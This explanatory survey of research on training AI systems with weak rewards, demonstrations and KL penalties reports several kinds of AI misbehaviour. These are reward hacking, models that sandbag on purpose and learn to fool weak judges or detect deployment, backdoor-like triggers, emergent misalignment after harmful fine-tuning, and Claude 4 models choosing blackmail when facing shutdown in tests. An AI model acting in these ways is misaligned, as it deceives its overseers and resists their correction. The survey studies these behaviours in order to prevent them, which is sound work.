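More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Once the experts have answered a question in Icelandic, the first such question can no longer trigger the switch, and the next candidate takes slightly longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it eventually falls below even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

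The proof uses events of the form "this is step T". A simple new event always lies ahead, because some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. That event could be too far ahead for any real system to reach, but there are also simple events nearby. After a million steps, the next power of two is 2^20, which a program can specify by the exponent alone. After a trillion steps, it is 2^40, and writing 40 instead of 20 takes about one more bit. A million times as much experience therefore adds roughly 0.7 nats to the bound for this kind of event.

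### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, as the reference policy. Mixtral also played a student, and the agent they trained played the teacher. A small model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward.

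An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a network that enforced a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into a conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more empty turns, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it moving towards the same pattern and only partly succeeded.

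GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers' behaviour in pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with less reward training.

| Comparison | Less-trained teacher better | Less-trained teacher more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mixtral against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Untrained Mixtral against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

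Doubling the length of the conversation without changing the total divergence budget halved the average divergence per token. But the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. A low divergence per token can therefore be misleading when one early change in behavior determines the rest of the conversation.

The experiment supports three of the four ideas behind the theorem: an imitator leaves some probability on things its demonstrators would not do, it is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour, and reward training can exploit both facts. It does not support the fourth, that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them, since silence is simple for a different reason. The evidence for the first idea is also indirect. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000.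 The researchers think it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing, but they didn't count. They also didn't vary the number of demonstrations or introduce an unprecedented event, so the theorem's most striking claim remains untested.

### Do trained networks resemble the ideal imitator?

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a critic may doubt that we can learn much about neural networks from it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is unrealistic, but regard it as a model of very careful and open-minded reasoning, which better systems may come to resemble.

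*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why that resemblance is limited. No computable predictor, and so no real learner, can learn every computable pattern, because we can compute a sequence that defeats it by choosing, at each step, a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The theorem about the imitator requires it to consider, alongside every model, a version that switches to maximizing reward, and a real network may give some of those versions negligible weight.

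Networks seem to share the ideal imitator's preference for simplicity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) describes large transformers, the networks behind language models, as biased towards low Kolmogorov complexity. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that keeping a network's weights small, a standard practice, already strongly favours short programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) reports only some indications of this preference.

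Networks depart from Bayesian reasoning in other ways. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry et al., 2025) reports small experiments in which transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to settle on a single explanation of their input. This might make the problem worse, because a larger number of unlikely behaviours would keep some probability.

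Cloning can also make the reference policy too narrow. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses a clone that copies the observed frequencies without adding one to each count. After a single demonstration in some state, this clone gives every other action there a probability of zero, so a KL penalty forbids good alternatives along with bad ones. In a state with no demonstrations, it still spreads its probability evenly. The paper proposes allowing a wider range of actions where there are few demonstrations, which made later reinforcement learning more effective on robot tasks. This would also weaken the anchor in those states, so a developer has to decide whether the reward is reliable enough to justify it.

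The objection is strongest against the theorem's final step. Mixtral could easily represent silence, but that is little evidence of how much weight a network gives to an elaborate plan for maximizing reward. A preference for simplicity isn't enough if the network can't represent the plan. But the two-outcome example and the table of counts don't depend on Solomonoff induction, so the basic weakness remains even if the theorem describes real networks badly.

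### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their proposed remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

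Suppose three models of the experts are equally plausible on an unfamiliar question.

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Recommend the attacker's product | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Ask an expert | | | | | 0.20 |

A policy that always recommends the product has a divergence of only 2.5 nats from the average, but its divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite because one plausible model assigns that reply zero probability.

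To decide which models are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If w is the prior weight of the correct model, the correct model stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − c/w. As long as it does, the pessimistic policy π_min never gives an action a higher probability than the experts do, and so

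$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\min})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$$

for every policy π. Any limit on the divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit applied to the experts themselves, which is the guarantee that ordinary cloning lacks.

The price is the questions. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t and A is the number of actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Big]\le\frac{A}{c^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

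The sum is finite, so questions become rarer, though they may never stop. But with ten actions, w = 0.001 and c = 0.00001 (a 99% guarantee), the bound is about 2.4 × 10^20, so the imitator could ask at every step throughout any realistic deployment.

The imitator did far better in a simulation where a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. It started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. However, the correct model was among the half million, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is often unrealistic. Choosing c also requires an estimate of w, and they have no general method for estimating it.

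When Cohen and colleagues proposed using the imitator as a reference policy, nobody knew how to build a tractable version for language models. The imitator has to track a weight for each model in a vast collection, whereas ordinary training produces one network with one set of predictions. A natural approximation is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them assigns to a reply. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. For example, if every network gives a harmful reply a 5% chance, the minimum is also 5%.

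The remedy also limits what a policy can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that we can often judge results even when we couldn't have chosen the actions that led to them. We might reward a cure for malaria even if it took steps no demonstrator would take. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for decent performance without catastrophe. Another commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the output looks normal. A summary that read "the teacher never replied" would have revealed the teacher's silence, but the commenter had not tested the idea.

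### Attempts since

Later work has used parts of this approach but has not made the full imitator practical. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, search for hypotheses that are cautious but still plausible, and leave practical safeguards as an open problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian weights. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it has seen. Over time, both how often it asks and how far it falls short of the mentor on average become negligible. The method requires a reliable measure of similarity, and progress is slow when situations have many features. With ten features, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about four million times as long.

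*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the most similar method that runs on existing models. Suppose a company has three models and believes that at least two are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all three. If it accepts nothing in r tries, it abstains. The chance of a harmful answer is at most r times the two safest models' average chance of giving one, whatever the third model does. An attacker would therefore have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the models.

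In a test with 30 prompts, one of three image sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% when it was allowed one try to zero when it was allowed four. But with only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

The method works only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the answer. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), removes abstention and tries to exclude unsafe models from the vote. But abstaining protects the user when the models disagree. The company could increase the overlap by training all its models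 on the same 100 demonstrations, but the models would then probably make the same mistakes on questions the demonstrations don't cover.

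## A few demonstrations before reinforcement learning from a weak judge

The company could also fine-tune the assistant on its 100 checked answers first, then run reinforcement learning with the reward model without using those answers again. Unlike keeping an imitation loss in the objective, this doesn't train the policy to imitate the checked answers during reinforcement learning. But it changes which answers the policy tries, and reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers it tries.

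### Good answers that the model never tries

GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt, often eight, then makes answers with above-average reward for the group more probable and those with below-average reward less probable. If all eight get the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. When a model gives a good answer 3.5% of the time, about 25% of groups contain at least one good answer. That share falls to 4% if the model gives a good answer 0.5% of the time, and to less than 0.1% if it does so 0.01% of the time.

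Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by rewarding four models for producing a particular film quote. They applied this training to each original model and to a copy first fine-tuned on a mixture of quotes, a fifth of which were the target quote. The table shows the percentage of outputs that contained the target quote.

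| Model | As it was | After RL | With demonstrations | After demonstrations and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

There is no fixed starting success rate above which training works. On a competition mathematics problem, another model started at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate in the table, but reached only 10.2%. When the reward gave credit for each of five steps in the solution, the same model reached 92.2%.

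Clay and colleagues' result shows that accurate partial credit can take a model beyond the successful behaviour it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes such existing behaviour more likely. One reason for this view is that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. Clay and colleagues could design their reward because they knew the solution to the one problem they were training on. A company with a weak judge seldom has such a reward, and demonstrations are then the easier way to get good answers into the groups.

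### Bad answers that the judge accepts

A model that does try good answers can still learn the wrong thing if the judge makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a judge by a number J, the share of good answers it accepts minus the share of bad answers it accepts. In a simplified model of GRPO, bad answers die out when J is positive, and the judge's errors only slow this down. Bad answers take over when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the same switch at J = 0.

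But J can change during training, because it depends on which bad answers the model gives. Suppose the company's judge accepts 80% of good answers, 20% of ordinary bad answers and 90% of persuasive bad ones. At the start of training, 0.1% of the assistant's answers are good, 10% are bad but persuasive, and the rest are ordinary bad ones. The judge then accepts 27% of all bad answers, so J is 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53 and the judge looks reliable. As more of the bad answers become persuasive, J falls towards −0.1.

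Suppose some demonstrations bring the assistant to 50% good answers and 0.1% persuasive bad ones. If the reward R is the judge's chance of accepting an answer, and the reference policy is the model at the start of reinforcement learning, the KL-penalized optimum multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R/β), as before. The table shows the resulting share of good answers.

| Starting policy | Before RL | After RL, β = 0.1 | After RL, β = 0.01 |
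|---|---|---|---|
| Without demonstrations | 0.1% | 0.4% | under 0.001% |
| With demonstrations | 50% | 99.2% | 2.2% |

At β = 0.1, training with the same judge ruins one assistant and makes the other nearly perfect. The demonstrations have to make persuasive bad answers rare as well as good answers common. If they had left 5% of answers persuasive but bad, instead of 0.1%, training with the judge would have raised that share to about 21%.

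The last column shows that the demonstrations delay the failure but don't prevent it. The judge still prefers persuasive bad answers, and with enough optimization the model will learn to produce them. In an idealized version of training without a KL penalty, taking more steps has the same effect as lowering β.

### Ability hidden behind a password

Researchers have tested this use of demonstrations on models that can do a task well but don't. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. This is like a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger produces the good behaviour. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

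On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, a single good demonstration usually recovered most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorize. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their full ability, however many answers they trained on.

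Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, using a reward that correctly identified right answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so poor at mathematics that the policy rarely found a correct solution. Fine-tuning first on a few middling answers from the larger Pythia 7B made reinforcement learning much more effective.

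The judge was accurate in nearly all of these experiments, so the main danger was that the model would never try a good answer. One variation hinted at the danger of an inaccurate judge. Rewarding programs with GPT-3.5's ratings instead of test results sped up training at first but eventually made the programs worse.

### A weak judge and a model that underperforms on purpose

In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) worked without an accurate judge. They trained models to sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. They then tried to restore full performance with both demonstrations and rewards from weaker supervisors.

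The news site The Decoder, in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, describes the experiment as a contest between two teams. The first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. The second had to undo this using ten verified answers and either a weak supervisor (GPT-4o-mini) or a very weak one (Llama 3.1-8B). The first team knew the second team's methods and could train against them. The table gives The Decoder's figures for the share of the model's full performance that each method recovered.

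| Training | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT on the very weak supervisor's answers | 40% in mathematics |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL with a weaker supervisor as judge | almost none in mathematics |
| SFT on a supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

Reinforcement learning alone failed in both of the ways described above. When a weaker model was the judge, the policy learned to write convincing wrong answers. When ten verified answers were the standard, the policy could not fool the judge, but it produced correct answers so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

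Many of the supervisors' demonstrations are wrong, so they are not a trusted set in the sense used here. But they are honest attempts, and training on them makes the policy attempt the problems too. Some of its attempts succeed because it is more capable than the supervisors, and the judge can then reinforce those. The initial fine-tuning also made the policy worse at deceiving the judge. The Decoder reports that combining this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning worked even on a model that had already learned to fool its supervisor.

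The third row is the most encouraging for a company with a small trusted set, because fine-tuning on ten verified answers did about as well as the full procedure with weak supervision. The demonstrations only had to bring out an ability the model already had. Similarly, in earlier classification experiments that used weak labels and then correct ones, strong models needed few correct labels for knowledge they already had.

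### When the model can tell training from deployment

These results depend on the model being unable to distinguish training from deployment. If a model follows the rule "answer well in training and badly in deployment", its good answers in training are consistent with that rule, so neither the demonstrations nor the rewards correct it. The rule works like a backdoor whose trigger, deployment, never appears in the training examples.

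Ryd and colleagues tested this by giving the model cues about which phase it was in. The Decoder reports that with the very weak supervisor, recovered performance fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the sandbagging and reinforcement learning then partly restored it, because the model learned to answer correctly in training while keeping its ability to underperform afterwards.

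The company would have to use the same instructions, formats and context in training as in deployment. That is easier for single questions than for an agent whose real work involves live customers and files. The Decoder also points out that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had already found that its models were getting better at recognizing tests. Recognizing training is a different task, but it also relies on small differences between an artificial setting and a real one.

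### Learning to reason from poor rewards

The sandbagging models already had the ability they were hiding. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that had to improve. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles with three kinds of poor supervision: training sets as small as eight problems, wrong answer keys, and rewards that the model generated itself. They kept only problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts but not every time, which mostly removed the difficulty of finding good answers to reinforce.

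Trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 percentage points on a standard test. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its maximum training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. It had largely memorized the answers, and many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. Its answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference.

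Rahman and colleagues corrupted answer keys by replacing the right answer with the model's own most common wrong one. This is harsher than a random error, because the model already tends to give the answer the faulty key rewards. With up to 30% of the keys wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. But Llama's results began to deteriorate when 50% were wrong, as did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which were probably rare in Qwen's earlier training.

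*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports worse results. With half of the labels wrong, none of five improved algorithms did better than plain GRPO, and all fell well short of training on clean data. On a hard competition test, accuracy began to collapse after 400 steps. Some of the disagreement between studies may come from their choice of baseline, since a model can improve with noisy training and still end up far below where clean labels would have taken it.

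Rewards that the model generated itself were less reliable than wrong answer keys. Rewarding confidence eventually led to collapse in every setting. Rewarding agreement with the majority of the model's own answers helped only the Qwen models specialized for mathematics. Another Qwen model learned to answer "0" to every science question. In one case it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, and it got full reward because it had also answered 0 in all its other attempts.

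Rahman and colleagues then tested whether supervised fine-tuning beforehand would let Llama benefit from reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with either full reasoning or only the written solution. After fine-tuning on full reasoning, Llama benefited from reinforcement learning both with eight problems and with majority-vote rewards. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, this fine-tuning helped only if Llama had also trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on solutions alone helped modestly, and only when Llama had the extra text and the answer keys were 70% wrong.

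The order of SFT and reinforcement learning therefore matters here too, but 43,500 verified demonstrations are 435 times as many as the company has. Bringing out an ability the model already had took ten verified answers, while teaching a small model to reason took far more. If the company isn't sure whether its model already has the ability, it can sample many answers to each of a few prompts and have experts look for good ones. One good answer in 50 attempts gives training something to build on.

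### Choosing where to start

The model with the highest score after fine-tuning isn't necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) taught three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles, one by working forwards, one by working backwards, and one by using both methods in random order. After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, all three solved about 80% of short puzzles. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles took the version with both methods above 95%, while the forwards-only version levelled off near 60% and the backwards-only version near 50%. The version with both methods had learned which one suited which puzzle, but none of the three discovered a new method.

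More fine-tuning can also narrow the range of answers the policy tries. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it was best to stop earlier than test performance suggested. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) cites conflicting experience from larger projects, including a warning in Meta's Llama 4 report that too much SFT may constrain later reinforcement learning. A company with 100 demonstrations would probably do better to show several good ways of answering than to repeat one style until the model memorizes it.

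### Once reward training begins

Demonstrations at the start can't correct for a bad reward later in training. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts with completely random rewards. Its score on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so a test of general ability would have missed most of the damage. With a broader set of prompts, performance collapsed in every area they measured, although this took longer in models that had been through more stages of training. The faulty automatic checker described earlier also did its damage after supervised training.

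The company would need to hold out some checked answers from the initial fine-tuning and use them to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. Since ten demonstrations can be enough to bring out an existing ability, it might fine-tune on 20 and hold out 80. A fall from 90% to 70% good answers would be fairly easy to notice, but a problem affecting 1% of answers would not. Alternatively, the company could keep an imitation loss or a KL penalty throughout training, but these have the weaknesses described in earlier sections.

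It is also uncertain whether ten answers would be enough against a model that had learned to underperform on its own. Ryd and colleagues created the behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which may have made it more superficial. In a toy task, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models password-locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. Their locks could also be fragile. On two of four tasks, even fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance.

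The sandbagging tasks were also short and had a single step. An agent that spends a day on a software project has many more chances to do poor work unnoticed, for example by reading the wrong data file or adding a hard-to-find error. A judge that sees only the finished project may accept it, and ten demonstrations can cover only a few of the decisions involved.

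## Mixing trusted examples into fine-tuning on harmful data

Suppose the company now wants its assistant to answer medical questions, so it buys 5,400 answers from a supplier and fine-tunes the assistant on them. Many of the answers contain subtle but dangerous mistakes. The assistant will probably give bad medical advice. It may also behave badly on subjects unrelated to medicine, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

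Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. After they fine-tuned a model on code with hidden security flaws, it suggested self-harm and expressed racist and sexist views in reply to unrelated questions. Later experiments produced it in a model with only half a billion parameters, and with data as mild as unpopular aesthetic preferences.

One explanation is that a model learns general misbehaviour more easily than narrow misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment fits the harmful data better and is more robust to small changes to the model. The researchers needed a KL penalty to make a model misbehave on only one subject, and the misbehaviour spread after a little further training without the penalty.

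If this is right, trusted examples should help, because a generally misaligned model no longer fits the training data best once the company mixes good answers on many other subjects into the 5,400 examples.

### How many safe examples it takes

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used four sets of 5,400 harmful examples: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. After training, each model answered 24 general questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence.

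The safe examples came from a public collection of harmless requests with good answers. Kaczér and colleagues either picked them at random or chose those that misaligned models found much less likely than an aligned model did. For an example d with prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, the loss of a model θ is

$$L_\theta(d)=-\frac1T\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Let $L_{\text{al}}(d)$ be the aligned model's loss and $\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)$ the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models. The example's score is

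$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. The small number ε keeps short, predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Losses of 0.01 and 0.03 would give a score of 2 without it, but only 0.18 with ε = 0.1.

The misaligned models were always trained on datasets other than the one being tested. To defend against insecure code, for example, the researchers used models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models seldom refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals made models less coherent, so the researchers removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

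The table averages the results for the 7B model over the four datasets. All figures are percentages of answers to the general questions.

| Safe examples added | Random: misaligned | Random: incoherent | Selected: misaligned | Selected: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| 1% (about 54) | 10.1 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 11.9 |
| 5% (270) | 2.2 | 18.5 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| 20% (1,080) | 1.2 | 29.6 | 0.5 | 12.8 |
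| 50% (2,700) | 0.4 | 26.4 | 0.2 | 13.4 |

Adding 54 safe examples nearly halved the misalignment rate, and adding 270 removed most of it. The company's 100 checked answers would make up about 2% of the harmful set, so on these figures between 2% and 10% of answers would still be misaligned. We can't tell whether the number of safe examples or their share matters more, because every harmful set was the same size.

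Selection made little difference at 1%. It helped mainly with larger amounts, where random examples left as many as 30% of answers incoherent. Random examples with answers written by the original model also avoided much of this incoherence, perhaps because the model did not have to learn an unfamiliar style.

The larger model was harder to protect. Without a defence, 30.3% of its answers were misaligned. Adding 1% selected and filtered examples lowered this only to 21.8%. At 5%, the rate was 4.5% with these examples, 5.2% with random ones, and 11.3% with examples selected without the filter for refusals. At 50%, the selected and filtered examples lowered the rate to 0.3%. These figures come from one training run per dataset, so the small differences between methods are uncertain.

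Mixing in safe examples did not remove the harmful behaviour on the original subject. On questions like those in the harmful data, the undefended 7B model gave misaligned answers 35.7% of the time, and the model trained with 5% selected examples did so 36.3% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a firm that lets customers fine-tune its models wants those customers to be able to teach unusual behaviour. The company's assistant, however, would still give dangerous medical advice.

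### What a KL penalty prevents the model from learning

Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for departing from its original, well-behaved version, without adding any examples. With a penalty weight of 0.1, only 1.6% of the 7B model's general answers were misaligned and 1.3% were incoherent. This was nearly as safe as adding 5% selected examples, and much more coherent. But the share of misaligned answers on the harmful subject also fell, from 35.7% to 19.2%, so the penalty reduced learning in general.

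The penalty's weight was hard to choose. A weight of 0.03 left 10.7% of general answers misaligned, while 0.3 left almost none but also prevented nearly all learning about the harmful subject. The number of safe examples was easier to choose, because adding more kept lowering general misalignment while hardly affecting that learning.

To see whether the penalty would also block harmless learning, the researchers made up arithmetic problems in which the symbols had changed meaning. In one version, "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of the altered problems, depending on the version. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, though it had no trouble with problems in which the symbols kept their usual meaning.

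With the penalty, the model still learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got none of these right, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The penalty probably didn't block learning here because the original model had no firm expectations in Faroese, whereas it was confident about what "+" means. The penalty is largest where new behaviour contradicts what the original model strongly expects, as with a brilliant answer that the reference policy almost never gives.

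A smaller test used reinforcement learning on school mathematics. GRPO alone raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. Adding a KL penalty gave 88% at a weight of 0.1 but only 61% at a weight of 1. Alternating GRPO with supervised training on safe examples gave 91% to 94% when the safe share was between 1% and 20%. Reward and accuracy rose together under GRPO alone, so we can't tell from this test whether the safe examples would have prevented reward hacking.

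### When the safe examples cover only some situations

Safe examples worked less well in an earlier study, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, close to the 270 that worked well for Kaczér and colleagues. Mixing them into the training data taught the model to behave well on those examples, but this generalized poorly to others. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent general misalignment also reduced how much the model learned from the medical data.

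The two studies' results differ partly because they used different score thresholds. Azarbal and colleagues counted an answer as aligned only if it scored at least 80 out of 100, since the original model never scored lower. Kaczér and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30, so an answer that scored 60 would be a failure in the first study but not in the second. The trusted examples also differed. Kaczér and colleagues drew theirs from a wide range of subjects, and when Azarbal and colleagues replaced their own set with a more varied one, it worked better.

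The best of the seven methods that Azarbal and colleagues compared was a KL penalty computed on the safe examples. Kaczér and colleagues had computed theirs on the harmful examples, where it directly opposes what the model is supposed to learn. A penalty on the safe examples lets the model change on medical questions but keeps it close to the original model elsewhere. It also preserves the probabilities of all the words the original model might have used, whereas imitation rewards only the one word in the example. This may be why the penalty was harder to satisfy by memorizing. Some trade-off between learning and alignment remained with every method.

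This kind of penalty depends more on a trusted model than on trusted answers. If the assistant was well-behaved before the medical training, the company could compute the penalty on thousands of ordinary prompts that no expert has checked. The company's 100 trusted answers would then be more useful for testing whether the assistant was well-behaved before that training. If the assistant already flattered its users, the penalty would preserve the flattery too.

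In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples, a user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation, and the user was always right. The model became better at mathematics, but it also learned to agree with users who were wrong. It still confirmed wrong divisors after the researchers added examples of an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Only adding corrections of wrong divisors stopped this, although results varied widely between runs.

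In an artificial task that tested coverage more closely, a model learned to name a colour from a position and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, such as positive emotions, with 15 words in each. Fine-tuning then reversed some of the colours for positive emotions only, yet accuracy in all the other categories fell from 100% to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category restored the right behaviour for that word but did little for the rest. Adding five words from a single category, with 20 examples each, also improved accuracy in categories missing from the added examples. The company's 100 answers would therefore probably protect more if they covered several topics, with several different questions on each, than if they answered reworded versions of a few questions.

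### Examples that carry over to unlike situations

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where they worked as agents and faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had not covered situations in which the models could use tools and act by themselves, so they fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous machines. The problem of choosing good examples is the same here, although nobody had fine-tuned the models on deliberately harmful data.

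The researchers first tried the most direct remedy. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

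An even better set of examples was very different from the tests. In these examples, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the near-copies with reasoning, bringing the rate to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training directly on scenarios like the tests had improved the test results but not the audit results.

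Revising the answers mattered more than revising the prompts. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude compared each answer with the relevant principles and rewrote it. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Skipping a similar revision of the prompts raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

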